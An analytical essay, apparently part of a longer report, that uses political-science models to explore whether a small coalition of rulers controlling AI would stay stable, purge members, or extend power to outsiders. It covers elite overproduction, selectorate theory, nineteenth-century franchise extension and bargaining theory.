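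Svolik's theory can account for Xi if the balance of power had already shifted towards him, but that explanation is worth little unless someone can measure the balance beforehand. Boix and Svolik try to do so indirectly. They use the end of the Cold War, and how far a country depends on a few exports, as signs of a shift in power between ruler and allies, and find that both affect whether dictatorships have legislatures in the way they predicted. They also find that leaders who govern through such institutions last longer and survive economic downturns better. Some of that may be the effect of the balance of power itself, since in their theory institutions survive only where the balance is already favourable.

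Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that a ruling party also makes the leader's promises believable if it really controls who gets political posts and its members expect it to last. Ambitious officials can then wait for advancement that does not depend on the leader's mood, so they have less reason to plot against him.

*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) distinguishes sharing the spoils of rule from sharing power. A deal shares power only if it gives the ruler something to lose by breaking it. In Saudi Arabia, for example, many citizens get well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of political organisation, but the jobs give them no means of holding the ruler to the bargain. Likewise, the five could share any amount of wealth without making any of them safer.

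According to Meng and colleagues, a ruler can ensure that he would suffer for breaking his word by giving others control over decisions or over armed force. Where institutions are weak, a promise to respect them is worth little. Where they are strong, a small concession may grow into a much larger one. Armed force works even where institutions are weak. An intelligence chief who commands her own troops can deter the president from cheating her, but she can also use them to overthrow him. So a ruler will share control of armed force only if his partner could punish him for cheating, would not overthrow him if he kept the deal, and would leave him enough to make the deal worth accepting.

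### When everyone waits for someone else

A larger number of powerful allies may not restrain a leader any better. Every ally benefits when somebody stops a power grab, but only the person who does it runs the risk, so each may hope that another will act.

In a simple game, a leader attempts a power grab that any one ally can stop by objecting. An ally who objects loses 1, but if nobody objects, each ally loses 4. A single ally would always object. When several allies decide separately, an ally expects to do equally well by objecting or staying silent if she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that nobody else will object. If all of them are equally likely to object, the chance that everyone stays silent and the leader succeeds rises from about 6% with two allies to 16% with four and 23% with twenty.

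The history of coups is consistent with this. Since 1946, army officers have been less likely to try to replace a leader when the ruling party was also strong, and party officials have been less likely to try when the army was strong. But the officers may have held back because they feared the party would side with the leader, not because they expected it to act in their place. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, emphasises this kind of division, arguing that regime members who lack cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator even when he shares power widely.

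Colleagues could ease both problems by talking to each other, so an ambitious leader has a reason to keep them apart. He can also keep holding meetings but tell each colleague something different in private.

### What control of AI would change

The five would still have no court to enforce their agreements, unless they could build AI that did so, and each would still be safer if the others were weaker. But Svolik's argument assumes a leader who cannot govern without allies, and in Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler with enough power of his own never has to bargain. If AI does the work of soldiers and officials, whoever gains sole control of it immediately has that much power.

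An ally's power would also be easier to take away. A general's power today lies partly in thousands of officers who owe him their careers, and a rival would need time to win them over or replace them. But if his power lies in giving one of the three approvals that the AI systems require, a rival who can change the access list can remove it in a second.

Svolik points out that soldiers strong enough to crush a regime's opponents are also strong enough to turn on the regime, so they can demand privileges and a say in government. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia kept his army small and poorly equipped for this reason, and elsewhere rulers' precautions against coups have helped to cause civil wars. Obedient AI used in place of soldiers would neither turn on the regime nor make such demands. But soldiers who might refuse an order have also protected some members of ruling groups from others,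 and replacing them with AI would remove that protection.

Secrecy could increase or decrease. People notice when tanks move or a minister loses his job, but they may not notice a few changed lines in the instructions that govern an AI system. On the other hand, a record of every command, open to all five members, would show them far more than any politburo meeting could. It would help only if each member could check it with experts she trusted. If all five relied on one executive's engineers to verify the record, he could deceive the other four.

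The balance of power might also shift faster. A general can't usually raise his strength from 5 to 8 overnight, but a member who gets the next generation of AI a few months before the others might. Nobody knows how large such a jump would be. If it were large enough, it would also undermine the assumption that allies can add their strength together. The executive and the intelligence chief are safe from the general because their strengths of 3 and 4 add up to 7, which is more than his 5. Armies add up roughly this way, but two older AI systems might be weaker than one newer one, however closely their owners cooperated.

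## Elite overproduction and what it predicts for a small ruling group

The models so far begin with a fixed list of rivals, but most ruling groups also face people who want to join them. An *elite aspirant* is a person who seeks one of a limited number of positions of power or high status, such as a judgeship or a seat in the cabinet. *Elite overproduction* occurs when the number of aspirants grows beyond the number of positions.

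The number of disappointed people can rise much faster than the number of aspirants. If 20 people compete for 10 positions instead of 11, the number who miss out rises from one to ten, although the number of aspirants has not even doubled. Peter Turchin, the scientist who popularised the term "elite overproduction", calls this a musical chairs problem in the Niskanen Center's *Are we overproducing elites and instability*. The US still has only one president, but he estimates that the number of Americans with more than $10 million, after inflation, rose tenfold between 1980 and the 2010s, and that the number of rich candidates for office rose roughly in step.

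### How failed aspirants become dangerous

Turchin's work builds on Jack Goldstone's 1991 book *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World*, which began what is now called structural-demographic theory. According to the theory, states break down when three pressures combine: ordinary people's living standards fall, the elite outgrows the positions available to it, and the state runs short of money and trust.

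Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds for decades, and then a small event releases it. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, say that the theory can forecast the pressure but probably not the event that releases it. They treat the 2020 killing of George Floyd by Minneapolis police as one such event.

The first two pressures are connected. When workers are plentiful, wages grow more slowly than the economy and employers keep more of what it produces, so more people become rich enough to seek high position. *Structural-Demographic Theory*, an outline on Turchin's website, counts people with new money or new degrees as aspirants, along with younger sons of established families who risk dropping out of the elite. Aspirants who fail and turn radical are called *counter-elites*.

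A counter-elite and a discontented public can each supply what the other lacks. A lawyer who has failed to become a judge can write, argue in public and run an organisation, but he needs followers, and a miner with a grievance can't bring down a government alone. In the summary of a 2024 talk, *Cliodynamics of End Times*, Turchin argues that frustrated aspirants harness popular resentment in this way to attack the established order. But in *When Elites Can’t and People Don’t Want to…*, about the American election of 2016, he borrowed Lenin's view that an angry public and a divided elite are necessary but not sufficient for a revolution. He thought the United States had both but lacked an organised revolutionary party.

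Turchin and Korotayev regard competition within the elite as the most important cause of instability. They report that even after living standards recover, instability continues until the surplus of elites is gone. If they are right, the five could not keep the peace just by making the public comfortable.

### The political stress index

Turchin combines the three pressures by multiplying them:

Political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

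| Factor | What it measures | How Turchin calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | How readily ordinary people would join unrest | (GDP per head ÷ a worker's wage) × share of people living in cities × share aged 20 to 29 |
| Elite mobilisation potential | How hard elites compete for income and office | (GDP per head ÷ average elite income) × (number of elites ÷ number of government employees) |
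| State fiscal distress | How weak the state is | (national debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government |

The first factor includes cities and young people because crowds gather more easily in cities and people in their twenties are easier to radicalise. The factors are multiplied together, so the index more than triples if each rises by half.

The number of elites enters the second factor, elite mobilisation potential, twice. Let e be elites as a share of the population, w a worker's wage divided by GDP per head, and λ the share of the population that works. Workers receive a share wλ of GDP and elites divide the rest, so the average elite income is (1 − wλ)/e times GDP per head. If there are s government employees per inhabitant, elite mobilisation potential is e²/[s(1 − wλ)]. Doubling the number of elites therefore quadruples it, because each has half the income and twice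 as many rivals for each post.

Growth alone does not lower the index, because wages, elite incomes and debt all enter as ratios to GDP. An economy could become a thousand times richer and still score the same if everyone's share stayed the same. Turchin built this assumption about what makes people rebel into the formula before any test.

### The forecasts

In 2010 Turchin predicted in the journal *Nature* that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. The prediction was bold because violent unrest had been falling for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country.

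Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast ten years later against a database of riots and anti-government demonstrations of at least about 100 people, using figures up to 2018. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and the pattern was the same in Britain. Most of the American events were peaceful, with five demonstrations for every riot, whereas riots had dominated the unrest of the 1960s.

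Turchin correctly forecast in 2010 that unrest would rise, which most people did not, but this is weak evidence about elites. He calculated the size and income of the American elite from workers' wages, using constants fitted to data, instead of counting the elite each year. We therefore can't tell from the forecast whether surplus elites or low wages caused the unrest. Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had built a full model. The theory could explain this if those countries were under the same pressures, but so could a shared shock such as the 2008 financial crisis. Turchin and Korotayev also compared their database with an independent one, but only up to 2010, just before the rise they wanted to explain.

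A further test is under way in Japan. *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan* (Orlandi and Turchin, 2025) tracks the stress index from the 1990s and projects it to 2050 under various policies. Orlandi and Turchin plan to check their projections in ten years. Turchin was still publishing the supporting analysis in instalments in July 2026, with *The Structural-Demographic State of Japan III*.

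### Proxies, dates and cases

Nobody can measure elite competition directly, so Turchin uses proxies that should rise and fall with it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), a review of his book *Ages of Discord*, lists some of them, including the cost of a year at Yale relative to a factory worker's income. The reviewer found the figures basically accurate but could not tell whether Turchin had picked the series because they fit his theory. The reviewer tried others, such as divorce rates and the exchange rate between the dollar and the pound, and got mixed results. He also thought Turchin was plainly wrong to treat medical graduates who can't find a hospital training post as a sign of too many elite aspirants, because the United States is short of doctors and government funding limits the number of posts.

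In *Why Theory Is Important*, Turchin replied that his theory determines which variables to use and does not cover exchange rates. He had also published its general predictions in 2009, before he tested them on the United States. This is a good answer to the charge that he searched for correlations, but a weaker one to the point about doctors, because a proxy derived from a theory can still measure the wrong thing.

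The word "elite" is also ambiguous. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* quotes Francis Fukuyama's complaint that Turchin's elite is sometimes the richest 1%, sometimes the richest 10%, and sometimes anyone with a degree and a professional job. If aspirants are people who want a comfortable income, the essay argues, American graduates mostly get one. If they are people who want rare positions, such as professors or famous novelists, there have always been too many of them. Overcoming Bias' *What is 'Elite Overproduction'?* questions why only certain periods deserve the name, since some high-status group is nearly always growing and losing status.

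The dates are flexible too. Turchin adds a second cycle of about 50 years to the long one, with peaks of American violence around 1870, 1920 and 1970. There should also have been a peak around 1820, but there wasn't. Turchin and Korotayev explain that conditions at the time were good enough to suppress it. That may be true, but a theory in which one cycle can cancel the other can fit a great many histories. Persuasion adds that Turchin's own count of riots and similar events in four northern states peaks between 1825 and 1835, while his theory requires it to rise in the 1850s and 1860s.

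The choice of cases may matter most. Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises that researchers have studied in detail, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. They admit that the first tests were partly circular, because Goldstone had used some of the same data to build the theory, but say that later researchers brought new data. Still, a list of crises can't show how often the same pressures built up without a crisis following. Researchers have begun to study such cases. The list includes Britain during Chartism, a mass movement for the vote that ended without a revolution, and Turchin's website describes a 2025 study of four societies that carried out reforms in time.

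### Conflict among the powerful alone

Two other models produce breakdown without a suffering population. *Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2025) simulates an upper class in which each person has a political colour and some people depend on others. At each step, the computer picks a person at random and then one of the patrons she depends on. If the two have the same colour, the patron gains another dependant; otherwise, he replaces her with someone of his own colour. Occasionally a person adopts a new colour, or a new dependency forms between two people at random.

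Nobody in the model sees the whole network or plans a revolution, yet when new colours appear at a certain rate, one colour dominates for a long time and then collapses abruptly. Sometimes another colour takes over at once, and sometimes a long period of disunity follows. The ten most powerful people tend to change colour before the majority does, so a split among them gives some warning.

Jochim and Bornholdt explain how numerous small purges can together produce long calm and sudden collapse. They assume the individual quarrels rather than explain them, since patrons in their model always purge dependants who disagree with them. Their simulations have no shortage of positions, so they do not test elite overproduction, and because they include at least 1,000 people, they may reveal little about a group of five.

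*Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) applies more closely to a small coalition, because its model behaves in much the same way with any number of factions above two. The factions contribute resources to a common pool and draw from it according to their power. Drawing more makes a faction more powerful, so it later draws even more. A faction can also rebel, which uses up resources but raises its power.

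A simplified version with five factions shows how one rebellion can lead to others. Each faction contributes 20 to a shared pool, and their power entitles them to draw 40, 25, 14, 13 and 8. A faction that leaves gets 12. At first only the weakest gains by leaving. Its departure cuts the pool to 80, which reduces the fourth faction's draw from 13 to about 11, so it leaves as well. The third would then get less than 11, so it leaves too.

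Lawson and Oak conclude that a state is least stable when its leadership is most powerful. Svolik found nearly the reverse, that colleagues can almost never remove a leader who has gathered enough power. The results differ because of what a dissatisfied member can take with her. In Lawson and Oak's model, she leaves with her own resources and gains power by rebelling. An executive who owns her own data centres and AI systems could do that, but a member whose only power is to give one of three approvals would leave with nothing.

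### While professionals and officials are losing their places

Turchin's theory applies only where many people aspire to elite positions and the population is worth mobilising. A country in which a small group was taking control through AI would probably meet both conditions for a while.

A surplus of aspirants can form because positions disappear, even if the number of aspirants stays the same. If 11 people compete for ten positions and AI eliminates nine of the positions, ten people miss out, just as when 20 compete for ten. Turchin's American model would be slow to reflect this, because it measures positions by government employment and treats that as a fairly steady share of the population. Replacing tax inspectors, judges and army officers with AI would change that share.

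Persuasion's main objection to Turchin would also be weaker. The essay points out that an American who fails to become a history professor can still earn a good living as an advertising executive or a university administrator. It contrasts this with South Korea, where law schools in 1960 produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and where most college graduates could not find work that matched their education. Student-led protests brought down the South Korean president that year, and the army seized power the next. If AI took advertising jobs as well as professorships, American graduates would be closer to the position of those Korean graduates. They might be angrier than the Koreans were, since many would be losing a rank they already had.

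Some of them would also know how to fight back. A dismissed colonel knows how the army communicates, and a dismissed official knows which ministries can't function without each other. After the American occupation authorities dissolved Iraq's army in 2003, some of its former officers joined the insurgency.

The five could try to pay these people off with generous pensions. That would be cheap and might satisfy an accountant, but not the colonel, who wanted a command, or a judge who thinks the new regime is illegal. Even a few hundred people like them could matter if they attracted followers, since Turchin's counter-elites have always been a small part of the population.

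Rivals are most likely to exploit outsiders in this period, while crowds and mutinous troops can still threaten the regime. The colonel needs crowds, and so might the president if he is losing to the general. Both have reason to make promises to the public, some of which they may keep, and to put unarmed people in front of soldiers.

### Once the group is closed

Suppose the five get through this period, and AI now does all the work of government. The stress index has no sensible value for such a regime. Nobody earns a wage, so calculating mass mobilisation potential means dividing by zero. A government that owns the whole economy doesn't need to borrow, so state fiscal distress is zero however much people hate the government. Turchin designed the index for states that tax and borrow from a working population, and we can't use it to predict whether this regime would be calm.

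A group this small can still have more heirs than seats. If each of the five members has three children who want a seat, 15 heirs compete for five seats and ten miss out. If members serve for 30 years on average, a seat opens about every six years, and if better medicine doubles their time in office, about every twelve. Heirs would then wait longer, and an impatient one would have more to gain by removing a sitting member.

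Ten disappointed heirs have no public to lead, unlike ten disappointed lawyers in a country of miners, but they know the ruling group's members personally and may know how their security works. If the general passes over his eldest daughter, she would do better to offer the president information about her father in return for the general's seat than to address a crowd. A theory of mass revolt explains little about such a plot, which has more in common with the coups that Svolik studied.

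The five could also keep the number of aspirants down. They would not need ambitious deputies if AI did the deputies' work, and they could refuse to admit anyone new. To please their relatives, they could create any number of grand titles and give each heir an island to govern. Some heirs would settle for that. But governing an island would give an heir no say over the army, and adding a sixth or seventh seat at the top would weaken the existing members' votes and change who could ally against whom.

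An expelled member would be the nearest thing to a counter-elite. She would have lost her position, and she would know the systems and which of her former colleagues distrust each other. That gives the others a reason not to let her go free. Neither side could easily make a credible promise to leave the other alone, so a group that expels its members may end up imprisoning or killing them.

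## The case that divided rulers treat the population better

A member of a ruling coalition who is losing to her colleagues can look for help outside it, and the people she asks can demand something in return. For example, a president whose rival, a general, has the army's support might offer miners the vote, or a court that will hear their complaints against the general, in exchange for a strike. A united coalition would have no reason to make that offer. Much of the evidence that outsiders gain from such rivalries comes from the nineteenth century, when small groups of rich men in Europe and the Americas gave the vote to millions of people.

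### How many supporters a ruler needs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out a general version of this argument, called *selectorate theory*, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power, which is roughly the ruling coalition as defined here. The leader can keep these supporters loyal with private rewards, such as cash, or with public goods, such as clean water, which also benefit everyone else.

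Suppose a leader has 1,000 to spend. He can divide it among his supporters or build a water system worth 5 to every person in the country. If he needs five supporters, the cash is worth 200 to each, so he pays cash. If he needs 500, the cash is worth only 2 to each, and they would all prefer the water system. With more than 200 supporters, the whole country gets clean water, although the leader cares no more about it than before.

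The theory also explains why some supporters stay loyal for small rewards. If a leader needs only five supporters and can choose them from a selectorate of 1,000, each of the five is easy to replace, and a challenger who took power would probably not include her in his own coalition. She will therefore accept less, and the leader can keep more for himself.

On this theory, division at the top helps outsiders only if it raises the number of supporters the winner needs. Two factions competing for the same five people may just pay those five more. *Why do elites extend property rights* (Langtry, 2024) cites several works which find that democracies provide more public goods, as the theory predicts. But democracies also tend to have a free press and independent courts, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the size of the winning coalition.

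### Widening the vote to end favours among insiders

The water example does not explain why a small coalition would admit more members. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, suggest that most existing members may lose from the way politicians buy support within the coalition.

A small example illustrates their argument. A country has 100 people with one coin each, and only 50 of them, the elite, can vote. The government can collect all the coins and either build a sewer worth 3 coins to each person or give the coins to voters of its choice. If one party promises the sewer, the other can promise 33 voters slightly more than 3 coins each and everyone else nothing. The second party wins by 33 votes to 17, and nobody builds the sewer.

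If all 100 people can vote, the same bribe wins only 33 votes out of 100, so both parties promise the sewer. The 33 voters who would have been bribed are about as well off with the sewer, and the other 17 members of the elite get something worth 3 instead of nothing. Before the election, none of the 50 knows which group she will be in, so they all have a reason to extend the vote.

The elite is less united in Lizzeri and Persico's full model, where voters also feel loyal to a party. Politicians direct their favours to the voters who switch parties most easily, and those voters oppose reform. The rest of the elite supports reform if the public good is valuable enough. If there is no public good worth having, the whole elite opposes reform, because new voters would only mean sharing the money with more people.

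This motive depends on scarcity. The elite has to choose between sewers and favours because it can't afford enough of both. Five rulers who could have both at negligible cost would not need anyone else's vote to get a sewer built.

### Britain's Age of Reform

Lizzeri and Persico apply their theory to Britain, where Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without a revolution. Cities had grown too fast for their drains and water supplies. In the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 years, and cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831 and 1832. Living in better districts did not protect the rich. William Farr, who compiled the country's mortality statistics, warned in 1838 that epidemics spread from the east end of London to the west.

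Town governments were badly suited to solving the problem. Many spent their income on feasts and salaries, and some rented land cheaply to their own members. Favours were common in Parliament too. In 1822 the reformer Lord John Russell counted how members had voted on spending he considered wasteful. Among members from boroughs with fewer than 500 inhabitants, 19 had supported it and one had opposed it, compared with 47 and 66 among those from boroughs with more than 5,000.

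Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, filtered water and paved roads. But spending on poor relief fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. Voting rules followed the same pattern. Parliament widened the vote in its own elections and those for town councils, while giving the richest property owners up to six votes each in elections for the local bodies that ran poor relief.

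This contrast is the best evidence for Lizzeri and Persico's account, because it suggests that the elite chose which decisions outsiders could influence. The elite shared control of drains, which protected its own health, and tightened its control of relief payments, which it would have had to fund.

The timing fits less well, because some historians date the main rise in sanitary spending to after 1867, more than thirty years after the first reform. They argue that shopkeepers who already had the vote resisted the cost until poorer voters outnumbered them. If they are right, a small extension of the vote gave power to people who blocked sanitary spending, and the poor had to wait for a larger extension to get it.

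### Rivals who recruit their own voters

An elite faction may also give outsiders the vote because it expects their support. *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise* (Llavador and Oxoby, 2004) models a contest between landowners and industrialists. The government can tax everyone and use the money to promote industry, for instance by building railways. Industrialists and factory workers gain from this, while landowners pay the tax without benefiting. The party in power decides how much a worker must earn to vote.

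Suppose there are 30 landowners, who want no tax, and 40 industrialists, who want a moderate one. Factory workers want a higher tax than the typical industrialist does. If only the elite votes, the landowners pull the tax below the level the typical industrialist wants. A government of industrialists therefore gives the vote to the 30 best-paid factory workers, to balance the landowners, but to no more, because additional workers would push the tax too high. A government of landowners gives no workers the vote unless farm labourers outnumber factory workers and will vote with their landlords, in which case it gives everyone the vote.

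Llavador and Oxoby find both patterns in the histories of 11 countries. Otto von Bismarck, the conservative Prussian leader, gave all men the vote in the North German Confederation in 1867 because he expected peasants to swamp the liberals. Denmark's Liberals took power in 1901 and then blocked reforms that would have given the vote to Social Democratic supporters. In Italy and Spain, where the elite was not divided in this way, voting rights hardly expanded until around the First World War.

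Rivals also took away people's right to vote. French conservatives removed 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850, after their opponents had won a series of by-elections. Canadian conservatives restricted the vote in 1885 in ways that favoured the farming elite. Competition for allies can therefore leave outsiders worse off if those in power expect them to support a rival.

The 11 histories illustrate the theory better than they test it, because Llavador and Oxoby have some freedom to decide which real party matches which party in the model. For example, they count Sweden's Agrarian Party as the liberal side until it split over trade in the late nineteenth century. They also place Britain among the countries where, under the theory, conservatives should oppose reform, yet they describe British Conservatives as favouring a broader vote than the Liberals did.

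### Protection and insurance

Sometimes the pressure comes from people who have become rich without gaining power. Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, argue that such people mainly want protection from the old elite. A factory owner under a landed autocracy may be rich, but the rulers can seize her money, so she wants institutions that could stop them.

In a simplified version of their model, a new middle class earns 100 and the landed elite takes 30 of it. A rebellion would cost the middle class 10 and have a one-in-five chance of ending the seizures. That chance is worth only 6, so the middle class puts up with them. If industrial growth doubles the middle class's income to 200, the elite takes 60. If the extra money also raises the middle class's chance of winning to one in three, rebellion is worth 20 and still costs 10. The elite can foresee this and may share power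 to avoid a fight.

Ansell and Samuels conclude that income inequality makes democracy more likely, because in a growing autocracy it is often a sign that a new middle class is becoming richer than the poor. They conclude that unequal landholding makes democracy less likely, because it strengthens the old elite. They report that statistical tests support both predictions, and compare Britain in 1867, which was industrial and very unequal, with China in 1880, where incomes were far more equal because nearly everyone was poor. But in their basic model, the poor play no part in the struggle over democracy. They benefit only when the middle class gets something it wants for itself but cannot stop others from sharing, such as public goods.

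The abstract of *Why did (not) the East Extend the Franchise?* describes insurance as another motive. Two elites bargaining over a country's wealth don't know which will be stronger later, so they may give the vote to a large but weak group.

Suppose a coin toss will give one faction 90 and the other 10. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction, each faction values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 30. Both would therefore prefer to let in new voters who keep 20 and ensure that each faction gets 40. In the model, this works only if the new voters are relatively weak and don't know exactly how strong each faction is.

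Abundance would probably weaken this motive less than the others. The five would not need protection from poverty, but any of them might accept a public vote on expulsions if it made her less likely to go to prison.

### Fear of revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain many of the same reforms without any rivalry within the elite. The elite in their main model acts as one person. At times, such as in a slump, the poor can threaten a revolution. The elite can offer them money, but the poor know the payments will stop when the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote solves this commitment problem because they can then set taxes themselves.

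In the model, if the poor can often threaten revolution, the elite has to keep paying them, so it can keep the peace without giving them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, created a welfare state before it became a democracy.

If fear of revolution explains the reforms, outsiders owe their gains to their own strength, and a united coalition would have conceded just as much. There is good evidence that rulers were afraid. Riots preceded the British reforms of 1832 and 1867, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said in 1831 that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Germany became a democracy in 1919 as its army collapsed and parts of it revolted. Sweden's conservatives gave way in 1918 amid an economic crisis and mass protests.

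Acemoglu and Robinson also doubt that British parties widened the vote to win elections. The Conservatives' reform of 1867 increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns, where the party was weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where it was strong. The Conservatives lost the next election. This evidence counts against the idea that the party was recruiting supporters, but not against Lizzeri and Persico's theory, in which reform need not favour either party.

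How governments spent money after the reforms is better evidence for distinguishing between the two accounts. Poor relief fell, when it should have risen if the poor had forced the elite to share its wealth. Lizzeri and Persico also cite a study by Aidt, Dutta and Loukoianova of western Europe between 1830 and 1939, which found that giving poorer people the vote shifted spending towards public goods without making governments larger.

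The record on taxes is less clear, partly because it depends on the starting date. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that British taxes more than doubled as a share of national income in the thirty years after 1870. Lizzeri and Persico point out that taxes in 1900 were still below their level in 1800, when Britain was at war with France. Income inequality fell after 1871, and health insurance and state pensions followed between 1906 and 1914. These changes fit the theory that the vote gave poor people a lasting claim on the rich.

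Both motives probably mattered, as Lizzeri and Persico themselves say. A divided elite seems to explain the reforms of the 1830s, which mainly helped towns and the middle class, better than it explains the German and Swedish reforms at the end of the First World War. The British reform of 1867 is harder to assign to either motive.

### What outsiders must be able to offer

Rivals treat outsiders better in return for their help only if that help can improve their chance of winning. Factory workers, for example, could outvote landowners, and the new middle class could fund a rebellion. The case therefore fails if AI leaves outsiders unable to help any rival win.

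The public can also help rulers without using force. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) describes rulers who hold elections to avoid coups. An election gives each rival a chance at the top job without a fight. Voters cannot make a defeated leader leave, but they will never re-elect one who ignored a defeat, so a defeated leader may prefer to step down and keep his chance of returning. Five rulers who trusted nobody inside their group to choose between them might let the public choose in this way.

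The public might get little in return. Bidner and colleagues' model has no redistribution or public goods, so its voters may gain only a more peaceful way of changing leaders. They note that the number of sub-Saharan African countries holding competitive elections rose from 9 of 47 in 1985–1989 to 38 in 1990–1994, but 37 of the 47 still fell short of full democracy in the later period.

Outsiders can also be valuable as producers, even to a united elite. In Langtry's model, people without property rights do not invest because they expect the elite to take whatever they make. The elite cannot credibly promise not to, but it can admit new members until each member's share of the loot is worth less to them than a public good. With the numbers in the water example, an elite of 180 would admit 20 more people and then stop. Langtry suggests China's economic reforms after 1978 as a real case. He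 also finds that an elite has less reason to admit new members when more of a country's wealth requires no effort from people without property rights, and in a coalition with abundance, that could be nearly all of the wealth.

Outsiders also need to stay useful after their side has won. A president who needed the miners to defeat the general might not need them the following year. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but many of the new voters lost the vote two years later. This is a counterexample to Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that an elite cannot take back the vote after granting it.

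## The case that rich rivals would reach a settlement

Rivals who know roughly what their odds of winning a fight are can avoid it by dividing the prize according to those odds. Suppose the general and one of the executives both want control of the country's factories. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, which would cost each a tenth of the factories' value. Fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of that value to each, so both would prefer any split that gives the general between 0.4 and 0.6 of it to a fight.

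Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If one side wins with probability p and the two sides' costs are a and b, the range runs from p − a to p + b. A stronger general with an 80% chance of winning would get more, between 0.7 and 0.9, but the range would be just as wide. People who dislike risk would accept even more splits, because a settlement avoids the risk of losing a fight.

Fearon measures the losses from fighting relative to what the winner stands to gain. If two rivals would gain little by beating each other, even minor damage would count as a large loss. Abundance could therefore widen the range of settlements that both would prefer to fighting, provided that the rivals want something it can supply.

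### Why plenty should make a coup less tempting

A participant in the online discussion *sense making about extreme power concentration* argues that people have less reason to gamble on a coup the closer they are to having everything they want for themselves. We can test this with a satisfaction curve that levels off towards a ceiling, like the one in the bottom row of the earlier table on contest spending.

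Suppose a member who consumes c has satisfaction of 1 − 1/c, and death counts as zero. She owns a fifth of the coalition's wealth. A successful coup would give her all of it, and a failed one would kill her. If her share is 2, success would raise her satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.9, so a coup is worth trying if its chance of success is above 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. If her share is 1,000, success would raise her satisfaction only from 0.999 to 0.9998, so the chance of success would have to be above about 99.9%.

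She may also enjoy ruling alone for its own sake. The table shows the chance of success she would need if ruling alone added nothing, a little or a lot to her satisfaction.

| Extra satisfaction from ruling alone | Her share is 2 | Her share is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 26% | 50% |

In the bottom row, sole rule is worth as much to her as the difference between death and complete material satisfaction. Even then, she needs better odds when she is rich. Wealth made rivals spend more freely in a contest over rank because the resources meant little to them, but in a coup they also risk their lives, and wealth makes those lives more pleasant.

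The argument is therefore stronger than it first looks, but it assumes that a member who does nothing is safe. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that her colleagues will kill her even if she does nothing, every figure in the table halves.

The participant cites Norway, which grew rich on oil without becoming noticeably more authoritarian. But Norway was already a democracy, with courts and elections to settle disputes among its leaders, and the five have neither.

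### Trading one aim for another

Rivals who want different things can sometimes both get most of what they want. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a struggle between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and people who want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means removing most habitats. Each side values complete victory at 100 and has an even chance of winning, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

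But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The other side could remove the animals the ecologists would miss least and keep some of every species. If each side thinks this compromise is 60% as good as victory, both do better with a certain 60% than with the 50% they would expect from fighting, even if the fight itself did no damage.

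Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies the idea to space. If most people want a pleasant human civilisation and a minority wants as many happy beings as possible, both groups could get nearly everything they want by giving the majority our galaxy and the minority every other reachable galaxy.

This works less well when both sides want the same resources and always want more of them. It can also fail between people who seem similar. In one of Forethought's examples, two people both care about worship but serve different gods, and each has more to gain by trading with an environmentalist than with the other. The president who wants to impose the old religion and the executive who wants to abolish it have a similar problem. They might agree on different laws for different provinces, but only if each could tolerate the other's laws in neighboring provinces.

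People who seized power together might have similar values, and so little to trade with one another. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives the example of employees who take over from inside an AI laboratory and probably come from similar backgrounds. They would quarrel less over what to do with the world, but they could still all want to be in charge.

### Who gets first place

Rivals cannot split first place, so they would need one of the alternatives to division that Fearon describes: one rival pays the other to give it up, they take turns, or they draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

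Payment is the usual way to reach a settlement, but abundance would make it much less useful. Napoleon could use American money, whereas a member who can already have any ordinary good has no use for a payment. The winner of first place would have to offer something still scarce, such as a veto over expulsions or the final say on a project. The president could keep the title and give the executive the space programme if she cares more about settling Mars than about ranking first, but he has little to offer her if she wants the title most.

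Some people would also take an offer of payment as an insult. Tomasik notes that offering people money for something they consider sacred can make them less willing to give it up, though they may exchange it for something else sacred to them. A president who believes God chose him to rule might refuse to step aside in exchange for a province but agree to do it for the sake of his church.

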